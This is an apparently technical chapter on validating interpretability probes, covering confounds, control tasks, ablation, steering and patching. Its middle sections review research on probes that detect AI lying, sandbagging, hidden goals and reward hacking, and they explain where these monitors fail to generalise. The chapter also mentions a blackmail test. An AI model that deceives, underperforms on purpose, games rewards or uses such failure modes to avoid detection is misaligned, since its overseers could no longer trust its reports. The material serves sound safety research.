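The classifier is right 95% of the time if all the envious passages in the training and test data are in the first person and all the others are in the third. Its accuracy falls to 50% on new passages with the cue reversed, so that only the envious ones are in the third person.

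The classifier has still learned something about envy, since its AUROC is 0.88 among third-person passages alone. Its 50% accuracy on the reversed data means that the cue influences its predictions as much as the concept does. Accuracy would fall to 5% if the classifier used only the cue and stay at 95% if it used only envy.

### Word counts and shuffled labels

The easiest test is to train a bag-of-words classifier on the same examples. On AxBench, this kind of classifier came within 0.03 AUROC of the best classifier trained on activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found something similar for harmful requests. Classifiers trained on open models' activations were right more than 98% of the time on held-out examples, and simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were right 84–100% of the time.

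The word-count test can't rule out that the activation classifiers relied on vocabulary, but it doesn't prove that they did, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways. Even if word counts had failed, sentence structure could still have been a cue. Length is worth testing separately, with a classifier given only the number of tokens.

The next test is to shuffle the labels, retrain and test on held-out examples whose labels are also shuffled. Accuracy should be about 50%. If it is clearly higher, the procedure has probably used the test data, for example to choose a layer. With 100 test passages and 32 independent layers, the best layer would reach about 60% by chance. Real layers are correlated, so the effect is smaller. Shuffled labels can't reveal a confound, though, and neither can the randomised labels in the Toronto study.

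### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed random labels that a classifier *can* learn. They studied classifiers for parts of speech. In their control task, each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "run" might always be an adverb. A classifier can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

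selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three classifiers had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the large neural network was much better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With linear classifiers, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4).

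*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor comparison for a real language task. The word "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that was 74.5% accurate on the control task, only 19.8 points lower than on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels, since they contain information about which word is present, and that is enough to look up its random label.

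*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure automatically penalises complicated classifiers, and the paper reports that it needs less tuning than selectivity.

For a concept library, the bigger problem is that selectivity doesn't detect confounds. A classifier meant to detect envy can learn to detect first-person writing instead. It doesn't need to memorise anything to do this, so it can still be highly selective. To test for this, we need a control task based on the cue we suspect.

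*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for classifiers that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that only position still predicts them. All 50 real classifiers had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

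For envy, we would shuffle the labels among the first-person passages and, separately, among the third-person ones. If every first-person passage is envious and no third-person passage is, shuffling changes nothing and the selectivity is zero. We then can't tell from the data whether the classifier has learned envy or the first person, and we need different examples.

### Matched pairs and new sources

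The most direct way to get such examples is to change the concept and keep everything else the same. The Toronto sentence pairs did this for sentence structure, and the Tylenol messages changed only a number. Wang and colleagues removed the concept and kept the cue by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

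The classifiers correctly labelled only 8–37% of these edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The classifiers had therefore learned a lot about how harmful requests are phrased. Rephrasing by a language model could also have made the requests look more like the harmless training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The classifiers also reacted to single words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

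We should also test on data that someone else collected for another purpose. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on harmless prompts from one dataset and harmful prompts from another, then tested them on two new collections of harmful requests. Accuracy fell from at least 98.8% to between 0% and 43%, and larger models did no better.

Random guessing would have been right half the time, so a score below that means the cue had probably reversed. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, and the harmless ones were mostly instructions. Many of the new harmful requests were instructions, so a classifier that had learned to tell questions from instructions would label them harmless.

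### Concepts that occur together

Some confounds are hard to remove because the concepts occur together. Envious people are often resentful, and most words usually have the same part of speech wherever they appear. An ordinary classifier predicts a property from the activations, so we can't tell from its predictions whether it is using that property or a correlated one. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from known properties of the text.

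The encoding probe is a ridge regression that uses all the listed properties at once. Its error measure is unexplained variance, which is 1 minus the explained variance. The researchers then remove one group of properties, fit the regression again and see how much the error rises. This invented example shows how to read the results:

| Properties in the regression | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
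| Envy, resentment and length | 0.70 |
| Resentment and length | 0.71 |
| Envy and length | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.76 |

Envy and resentment together explain 0.06 of the variance. Envy explains 0.01 that the other properties can't, and resentment adds nothing to what the others explain. The method can't divide the remaining 0.05 between envy and resentment.

Shen and colleagues tested BERT and several versions of a speech model called wav2vec2. In the basic speech model, ordinary classifiers identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. However, removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe raised the error more than removing the speaker did, so the classifiers' higher accuracy on speakers does not mean that the activations mainly encode the speaker.

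A version of the model trained to identify speakers gave the opposite result. In its top layers, the speaker accounted for almost all the explained variance and speech sounds accounted for almost none, although an ordinary classifier could still detect the sounds.

The method also helped separate grammar from vocabulary. The researchers represented each word's meaning with a list of 100 numbers, and added its part of speech and its place in the sentence structure. In all three models, vocabulary contributed more than grammar, but removing grammar still raised the error. The models' grammatical information is therefore not just a by-product of which word is present.

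The size of these contributions depends partly on how many numbers describe each property. When the researchers cut the vocabulary list from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to 57% of the original, and with 10 it fell to 29%. Comparing the same property across models is therefore safer than comparing different properties. The method controls only for the properties someone has listed.

A concept can be easy to detect even if it accounts for very little of the variance, as with the speech sounds. So if envy made only a small contribution in an encoding probe, that wouldn't mean an envy classifier was detecting something else.

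### Deception as a hard case

Deception is especially hard to test because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Many studies use the narrower concept of lying, which means stating something the model believes to be false.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential deception classifier that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The training examples are factual statements, such as one about the size of blue whales. Each appears after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The classifier learns to tell which instruction the model received. It does not use the last five tokens of each statement, which makes it harder to learn whether the statement is true. On tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately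 underperformed, its AUROC was above 0.96.

Natarajan and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind on Gemma-2-9B and tested them on ten other datasets:

| Instructions used in training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The generic classifier's scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, while classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. An ordinary held-out test would produce only those near-perfect scores, because its training and test examples come from the same dataset.

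The researchers conclude that developers should choose a classifier for the kind of deception they are worried about. The 0.797 overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose each pair by looking at the test results. In a fairer test, where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching classifier beat the generic one for 12 of 16 kinds.

#### False alarms

The generic classifier also flagged many harmless requests for fiction. In another case, it flagged a truthful answer about known software problems, given by a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation. The classifier may have detected the pressure to lie, or just a situation in which lying would be expected. Natarajan and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up by Parrack and colleagues found similar false alarms on fiction and role-play.

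#### Changing the subject but not the cue

Good results on a new subject can be misleading if the cue stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained classifiers on lies about geography, science or history and tested each on the other two subjects. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But every lie followed a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the classifiers may have learned this difference and says a stricter test would use another format for the lies.

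Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, changed the format between training and testing. They trained a classifier on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading datasets and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Classifiers trained on the new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to classify these examples.

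The original classifier had relied on the wrong directions. When the researchers limited it to 8–15 directions that worked on the new data, it did almost as well as classifiers trained on that data. This selection requires labelled examples from the new source. Having a language model choose the directions from descriptions alone helped less, raising one score from 0.706 to 0.881 but another only from 0.606 to 0.662.

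In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual link between lying and saying something false. In one dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on this dataset and on one where models changed their answers to please the user. A classifier trained on the reversed data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. One trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, which suggests that varied training data can help a lot, though it doesn't guarantee success on a kind of lie that the training data leaves out.

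#### When two labels are identical

In some training data, no analysis can separate the concept from the cue. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. In the experiment, a model has a secret number, either 0 or 1, and must tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true number always matches the answer the model should give, so a classifier for one is also a classifier for the other.

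For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play this game, a truth classifier trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. When scored on the answer the model should give, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.994. A classifier trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. This shows only that information about the truth was still there, because that classifier had about twice as many examples and the prompt stated the secret number. A researcher who saw only the score of 0.006 might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied.

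Held-out data with the same cues can't show whether a classifier detects the concept or a cue that accompanies it. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two truth classifiers both had perfect accuracy on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an accuracy of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

#### The same words, true and false

The strictest test of a lie detector compares lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Geometry of Lies*, using a dataset in which models often deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, so checking whether the reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. The researchers therefore selected 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all said "I do not know the answer."

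One test used directions computed by difference in means from role-play as deceptive and honest characters. The three main directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, below the 97.5th percentile for random directions, which was 0.733. Random directions can score this high probably because the lies and the honest answers respond to different questions. One of the three directions was computed from role-play as characters who deny what they know. Over the whole dataset, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly detecting denials.

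The researchers then built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, clearly above the random directions. It also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The questions still differed, so the direction may have partly detected their subject matter.

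Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a similar control into their training data. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers and controls for length and number of messages. In much of it, the user follows up an answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?":

| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
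| Honest | Honest | Lie |
| Deceptive | Lie | Honest |

Neither the first answer nor the reply alone reveals whether the reply is a lie, so a classifier has to combine the two.

The researchers tested their classifiers on two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one of these goals, which was a lie for one model and true for the other. The most complex classifier, a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens, separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording of the denials can't explain this result, but other differences between the models could. In a related test, classifiers separated a model's true goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which is harder to explain by differences between models.

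#### Doubts about the labels

These tests assume that the researchers know which answers are deceptive. Bilal Chughtai, who helped develop the 2025 classifier, has since questioned this assumption with two colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). They argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

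One example comes from a benchmark in which the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described the agent snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another case, telling Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, seemed to change what it believed about itself. If so, it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

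A classifier trained on examples like these might detect role-play. Its false alarms on fiction would then come from its training labels. Labelling answers as deceptive based on the model's written reasoning would make the labels clearer, but would miss any deception the model doesn't put into words.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking classifiers

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) presents classifiers for detecting it. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the classifiers work.

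The company computed a direction by difference in means from simple synthetic examples of code, then looked for internet text that scored high on it. One result was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Both are ordinary prose, so the direction isn't limited to the format of the training examples. However, since these texts discuss cheating, they don't show whether the direction distinguishes a model that cheats from one that only discusses it.

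Goodfire also reports that the classifiers generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning. Testing this on real tasks is difficult because reward hacking is so common. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks. Where the rate is 96%, a classifier that flags every run has 96% precision and perfect recall. The false positive rate, which is the share of honest runs flagged, is more informative, but only 4 runs in 100 are honest and can be used to measure it.

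The tasks may also be a confound. Goodfire notes that broken environments and impossible tasks encourage cheating, so a classifier could score well by recognising those conditions. We would compare honest and cheating runs of the same task to rule this out.

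## Testing whether the model uses what the classifier detects

Even if a classifier detects envy itself and not a confound, the model may not use that information. This matters little when searching documents for envy, but a lot when trying to find out why a model refused a request, because the detected information can explain the refusal only if it affected the output.

### Readable but unused

The usual argument from a good classifier to a claim about the model has four steps:

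1. The classifier detects envy on new text, and no confound explains its accuracy.
2. So the activations contain information about envy.
3. The model computes its output from those activations.
4. So the model uses the information about envy to compute its output.

The last step doesn't follow, because the later layers may depend only on other parts of the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that shows the gap. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes

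output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Suppose that x is how envious a text is, and that the output is the model's score for "jealous" as the next word.

| Part of the activation | Value | Weight in the output | Can we read envy from it? | Does it affect the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, the unused copy | x | 0 | Yes | No |
| h₂, the dormant number | 0 | 2 | No | Only if someone changes it |
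| h₃, the working copy | x | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A classifier that reads h₁ detects envy perfectly, but we could set h₁ to any value without changing the output.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that classifiers can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. Classifiers trained on the resulting networks' activations still told past from present tense with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data, accuracy was 80–83%.

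Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another algorithm had learned from other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above chance. Some present-tense sentences probably slipped into the training data, since the rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time. But the researchers also ran a cleaner experiment, where the task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was useless for the task, but a classifier could still detect it well above chance.

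These networks were small and had one narrow task. A large language model predicts all kinds of words, so most properties of a text are useful for something it does. Any claim that it uses a concept therefore has to specify which output the concept affects. For example, tense probably affects which verb comes next, but it may have no effect on whether the model refuses a request.

### Sensitivity to a direction

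The cheapest test is to work out how the output would respond to a tiny step along the concept's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors", and apply it to image classifiers. They train a linear classifier to separate, say, photos of striped objects from random photos, and take its direction v, with length one. For a photo with activation h, the sensitivity of the "zebra" score to stripes is

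S = ∇f(h) · v

where f(h) is the "zebra" score that the rest of the network computes from h, and ∇f(h) is its gradient. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.01 along v raises the score by about 0.004. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. For a language model, we could replace the zebra photos with a set of texts and the "zebra" score with the score for a particular next word.

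Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the direction repeatedly, typically 500 times, using different random photos as negatives each time. They then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction were equally likely to raise or lower the class score. In two widely used networks, the results mostly matched expectations where the answer seemed obvious. For example, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds.

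A concept can pass the comparison with 0.5 too easily. In the tiny network above, the gradient is (0, 2, 1) for every text, so the TCAV score is 0 or 1 for any direction, including a random one. The last layer of a language model behaves roughly the same way. We should therefore also compute scores for many random "concepts" and check whether the real concept's score clearly differs from theirs. The TCAV score also uses only the sign of S, so a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 10. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about adversarial attacks on such tools, describes a variant that avoids both problems. It averages the sensitivities and compares the result with that for random images.

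A more basic limitation is that sensitivity measures what would happen if the activation changed, even if it never does. The tiny network's sensitivity is 0 for the unused copy and 1 for the working copy, but 2 for the dormant number, which is zero on every text. The test is also affected by any confounds in the classifier. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes using a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs often wear suits and ties. An output sensitive to that direction might therefore be responding to clothes.

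### Removing the concept

If a model uses a concept, removing the concept from its activations should make its predictions worse. To remove a single direction w of length one, we compute

h′ = h − (h·w)w

In the tiny network, removing the unused copy turns (x, 0, x) into (0, 0, x). The output stays the same because the copy the network uses is still there, and a new classifier would find it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the unchanged output that the network doesn't use envy.

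Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deal with such copies by repeating the removal:

1. Train a linear classifier for the property and remove the directions it uses.
2. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its directions too.
3. Stop when a new classifier is at most one percentage point better than always choosing the commonest label.
4. Have the model predict words from the altered activations, and measure how much its accuracy falls.
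5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the damage.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Always choosing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
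|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 types | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

The classifier could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information from the activations did not lower the model's accuracy. Part of speech was only slightly easier to detect, and removing it lowered the model's accuracy by 32 percentage points. Across the six properties tested, classifier accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in the model's accuracy (0.085), although six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

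The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing random directions instead did almost as much harm. Elazar and colleagues tested whether the procedure removed more than the intended property by giving the model the correct label for each word and retraining its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

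In the test on phrases, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions, so BERT may use this information slightly after all. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, where this test would miss it.

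Even repeated removal can leave copies of a concept. The procedure stops when linear classifiers fail, but later layers are nonlinear and may recover information those classifiers miss. In a large language model, later layers can also draw on the activations of earlier tokens, so removing envy from one token may have little effect. Makelov and colleagues point out that some normally inactive components start working when others are disabled. So if removing a concept does no damage, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

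Removing individual SAE features has given mixed results too, as the comparison with artificial features in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* showed.

### Steering and patching

Steering tests whether adding a direction to the model's activations changes the output as expected from the direction's label. Adding Anthropic's emotion directions changed several behaviours as expected, including blackmail. A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because some directions on AxBench detected concepts well but steered badly.

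Steering too strongly can give misleading results. Suppose that envy scores on ordinary text range from −2 to 5. If we add enough of the envy direction to push the score to 40, the model is in a state that no text produces, and its behaviour may have little to do with how it treats envious text. We should measure the normal range first and stay within it. We should also compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length.

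Subtracting a direction can also affect unrelated words. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, but words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their output weights happened to point away from the concept. The researchers changed their method so that it could only lower a word's score.

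Patching keeps the score in its normal range by copying it from another text. If texts A and B have activations h_A and h_B, we replace h_A with

h_A + (h_B·v − h_A·v)v

This gives text A the same score as text B along the direction v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. But the resulting activation can still be a combination that no text produces. In the tiny network, let v be (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the unused copy with the dormant number in equal parts. Patching from a text with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

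2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

We got the output for the more envious text because the unused copy supplied the difference between the texts and the dormant number turned that difference into an effect. The network never uses this path on its own, so we have not found where it stores envy.

#### A dispute about GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" and looked for it in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The task was to name the person who receives something in a story about two people. If the story introduces Mary and John and then has John give something away, the answer is Mary. They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, choosing the one that changed the model's answers most when patched. They did this both for the neurons inside one layer's MLP and for the activations passed between layers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the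 model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Between layers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The best single direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next weights respond to | 14% | 128% |

Replacing one direction inside the MLP had a large effect, but replacing everything there had almost none. So this MLP normally contributes little to the choice of name, and the patch works only because it creates a mismatch between that direction and the rest. Makelov and colleagues think it is unlikely that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out, because such pairs would then have to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model.

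The same mechanism may explain how other researchers could change a fact in a model, such as where a landmark is, by editing layers that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant path.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that these effects are facts about a network's geometry that a good method ought to discover. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own earlier study of a different task. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the model's preference for the right name. In an average case, reducing that preference by 47% would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to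 1 to about 6 to 1, and a few components with effects this large could together reverse the answer.

Wu and colleagues mainly object that the test for illusions (the last row of the table) can reject a genuine direction. They apply it to the working copy in the tiny network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The component of this direction along the output weights (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that component from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect disappears and the working copy looks like an illusion.

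This calculation, however, uses a patching formula that assumes a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If we rescale it, the patch gives an output of 5 and the working copy passes. But the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) also passes after rescaling, because in a network with only one output, the weights respond to the same part of every direction. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable. The GPT-2 result doesn't depend on this test alone, since replacing the whole MLP activation also had almost no effect.

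For concept libraries, the practical risk is smaller than the dispute might suggest, because most libraries read the activations passed between layers, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions and where their own direction held up. Patching the whole activation is still a useful check. If one direction has a large effect and the whole activation has none, the model probably doesn't use that direction in the way the patch does.

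### Steerling-8B

All these tests examine a finished model, which nobody trained to use the concepts in a library. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, released in 2026, so that labelled concepts would be part of its computation. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum over the known concepts, which come from the Atlas library. Each concept has a learned direction Kᵢ and a value kᵢ between 0 and 1, and contributes kᵢKᵢ. The second part, u, is a similar sum over the unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder is ε. In the later stages of training, each token used only its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones.

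The output layer gives each possible token y a score by taking the dot product of h with a list of weights W_y. The score therefore splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The known part splits further into one term per concept. If envy has a value of 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 2 with the weights for "jealous", envy contributes exactly 1.8 to the score for "jealous".

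The loss in ability seems moderate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%.

#### How much of the output passes through concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each prediction that comes from concepts as

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

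Labelled and unlabelled concepts together contributed an average of 87.6% of the score before instruction training and 89.3% after it. These figures are compatible with labelled concepts contributing most of the score or very little of it. For example, if labelled concepts contribute 1 to a score, unlabelled ones 6 and the remainder 1, the combined share is 87.5%. It is also 87.5% if labelled concepts contribute 6 and unlabelled ones 1.

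The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If two concepts contribute 10 and −9 and the remainder contributes 1, the score is 2. Half of that score comes from the remainder, but the formula gives the concepts a share of 95%.

Madsen and colleagues define the remainder as h − k − u, so the three parts add up to h whatever k and u are. Random directions with random labels would give an equally exact split. The definition also means that if the model keeps the whole remainder, its output is the same as it would be without the concept module. A LessWrong post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, raises a similar worry, that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions.

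Removing the remainder is a more informative test. During training, the researchers randomly dropped parts of it, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to discourage the model from relying on it. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing the remainder from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the known and unknown concepts together carry most of what the model needs for those tasks. However, when the researchers compared designs on smaller models, leaving out the remainder during training weakened the models enough that the researchers decided to keep it.

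#### Whether the labels are true

A concept's contribution to an output score can be calculated exactly and still be mislabelled. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to each output score would be correct, but a reader would credit all of it to sports. The training penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts, which makes the contributions easier to separate but can't ensure that each label is complete. The measure of overlap also rose from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction training.

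Several exact splits of one activation can also name different concepts. In the earlier sparse autoencoder example, two directions could rebuild an activation exactly, and so could a single third direction. The first two might be labelled "resentment" and "desire", and the third "envy". Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* acknowledges that no ground truth favours one decomposition over another. Fixing the library before training makes the choice consistent, but the labels still need separate evidence.

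Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose scores each concept's direction raises most, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well they fitted the concept's label. The average rating was 3.77 before instruction training and 3.81 after it, which suggests that most labels fit reasonably well. These ratings test a concept's effect on the output, not which texts activate it. For identifying which held-out texts contain a concept, Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 0.962, though the reference labels presumably come from the Atlas annotator, which is another model.

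The researchers also steered the model with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
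| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the same version of the model. Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' directions. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model never having encountered added directions during training. Adding a concept's own direction can therefore push even a model built from concepts outside its normal range.

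The further training therefore included short phases in which the researchers added a concept's direction and trained the model to activate that concept and write words typical of it. Successful steering after such training is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction when nobody adds it. But the phases seem to have improved fluency more than they strengthened the concepts. In a smaller trial comparing training with and without them, they raised the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24, and the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14.

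## What may be concluded from a label

A researcher who reports that a classifier "detected desperation" in a chat could mean that the word appears there, that the user is desperate, or that the model is. Each claim needs its own evidence. A high score can be evidence that the user is desperate without being evidence that the model is.

In one of the 12 messages that Sofroniew and colleagues wrote to test their emotion directions, the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left, has just got an eviction notice and doesn't know what to do. The message implies desperation without naming it. Suppose that "desperate" scores high at the colon just before Claude's reply, as the intended emotions generally did.

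### Six claims from one score

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The text mentions desperation | The word or a listed synonym appears |
| The text is an instance of it | A reader who applies a written definition agrees |
| The model represents it | The score separates desperate texts from others on new text, and no confound explains this |
| The model is about to express it | The score predicts what the model writes next |
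| The model acts on it | Changing the direction changes a particular choice, more than comparable changes do |
| The model is in that state | A definition of the state that applies to a model, and a test that the model could fail |

A word search settles whether the text *mentions* desperation, and here the answer is no.

Whether the message is an instance of desperation depends on the definition. "Desperate" can mean having almost no hope or being ready to try anything. The user fits the first meaning, but nothing in the message suggests the second. The second seems more relevant in Anthropic's blackmail test, so the same label may cover two different things.

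To show that the model *represents* desperation, we have to rule out other explanations for the score. Sofroniew and colleagues computed which words each direction makes more likely, and the top five for "desperate" included "urgent" and "bankrupt". The direction may therefore partly detect money trouble, which fills the eviction message. We could test this with one text in which a landlord calmly describes an eviction and another about a climber whose rope is fraying. If the direction represents desperation, the first should score low and the second high.

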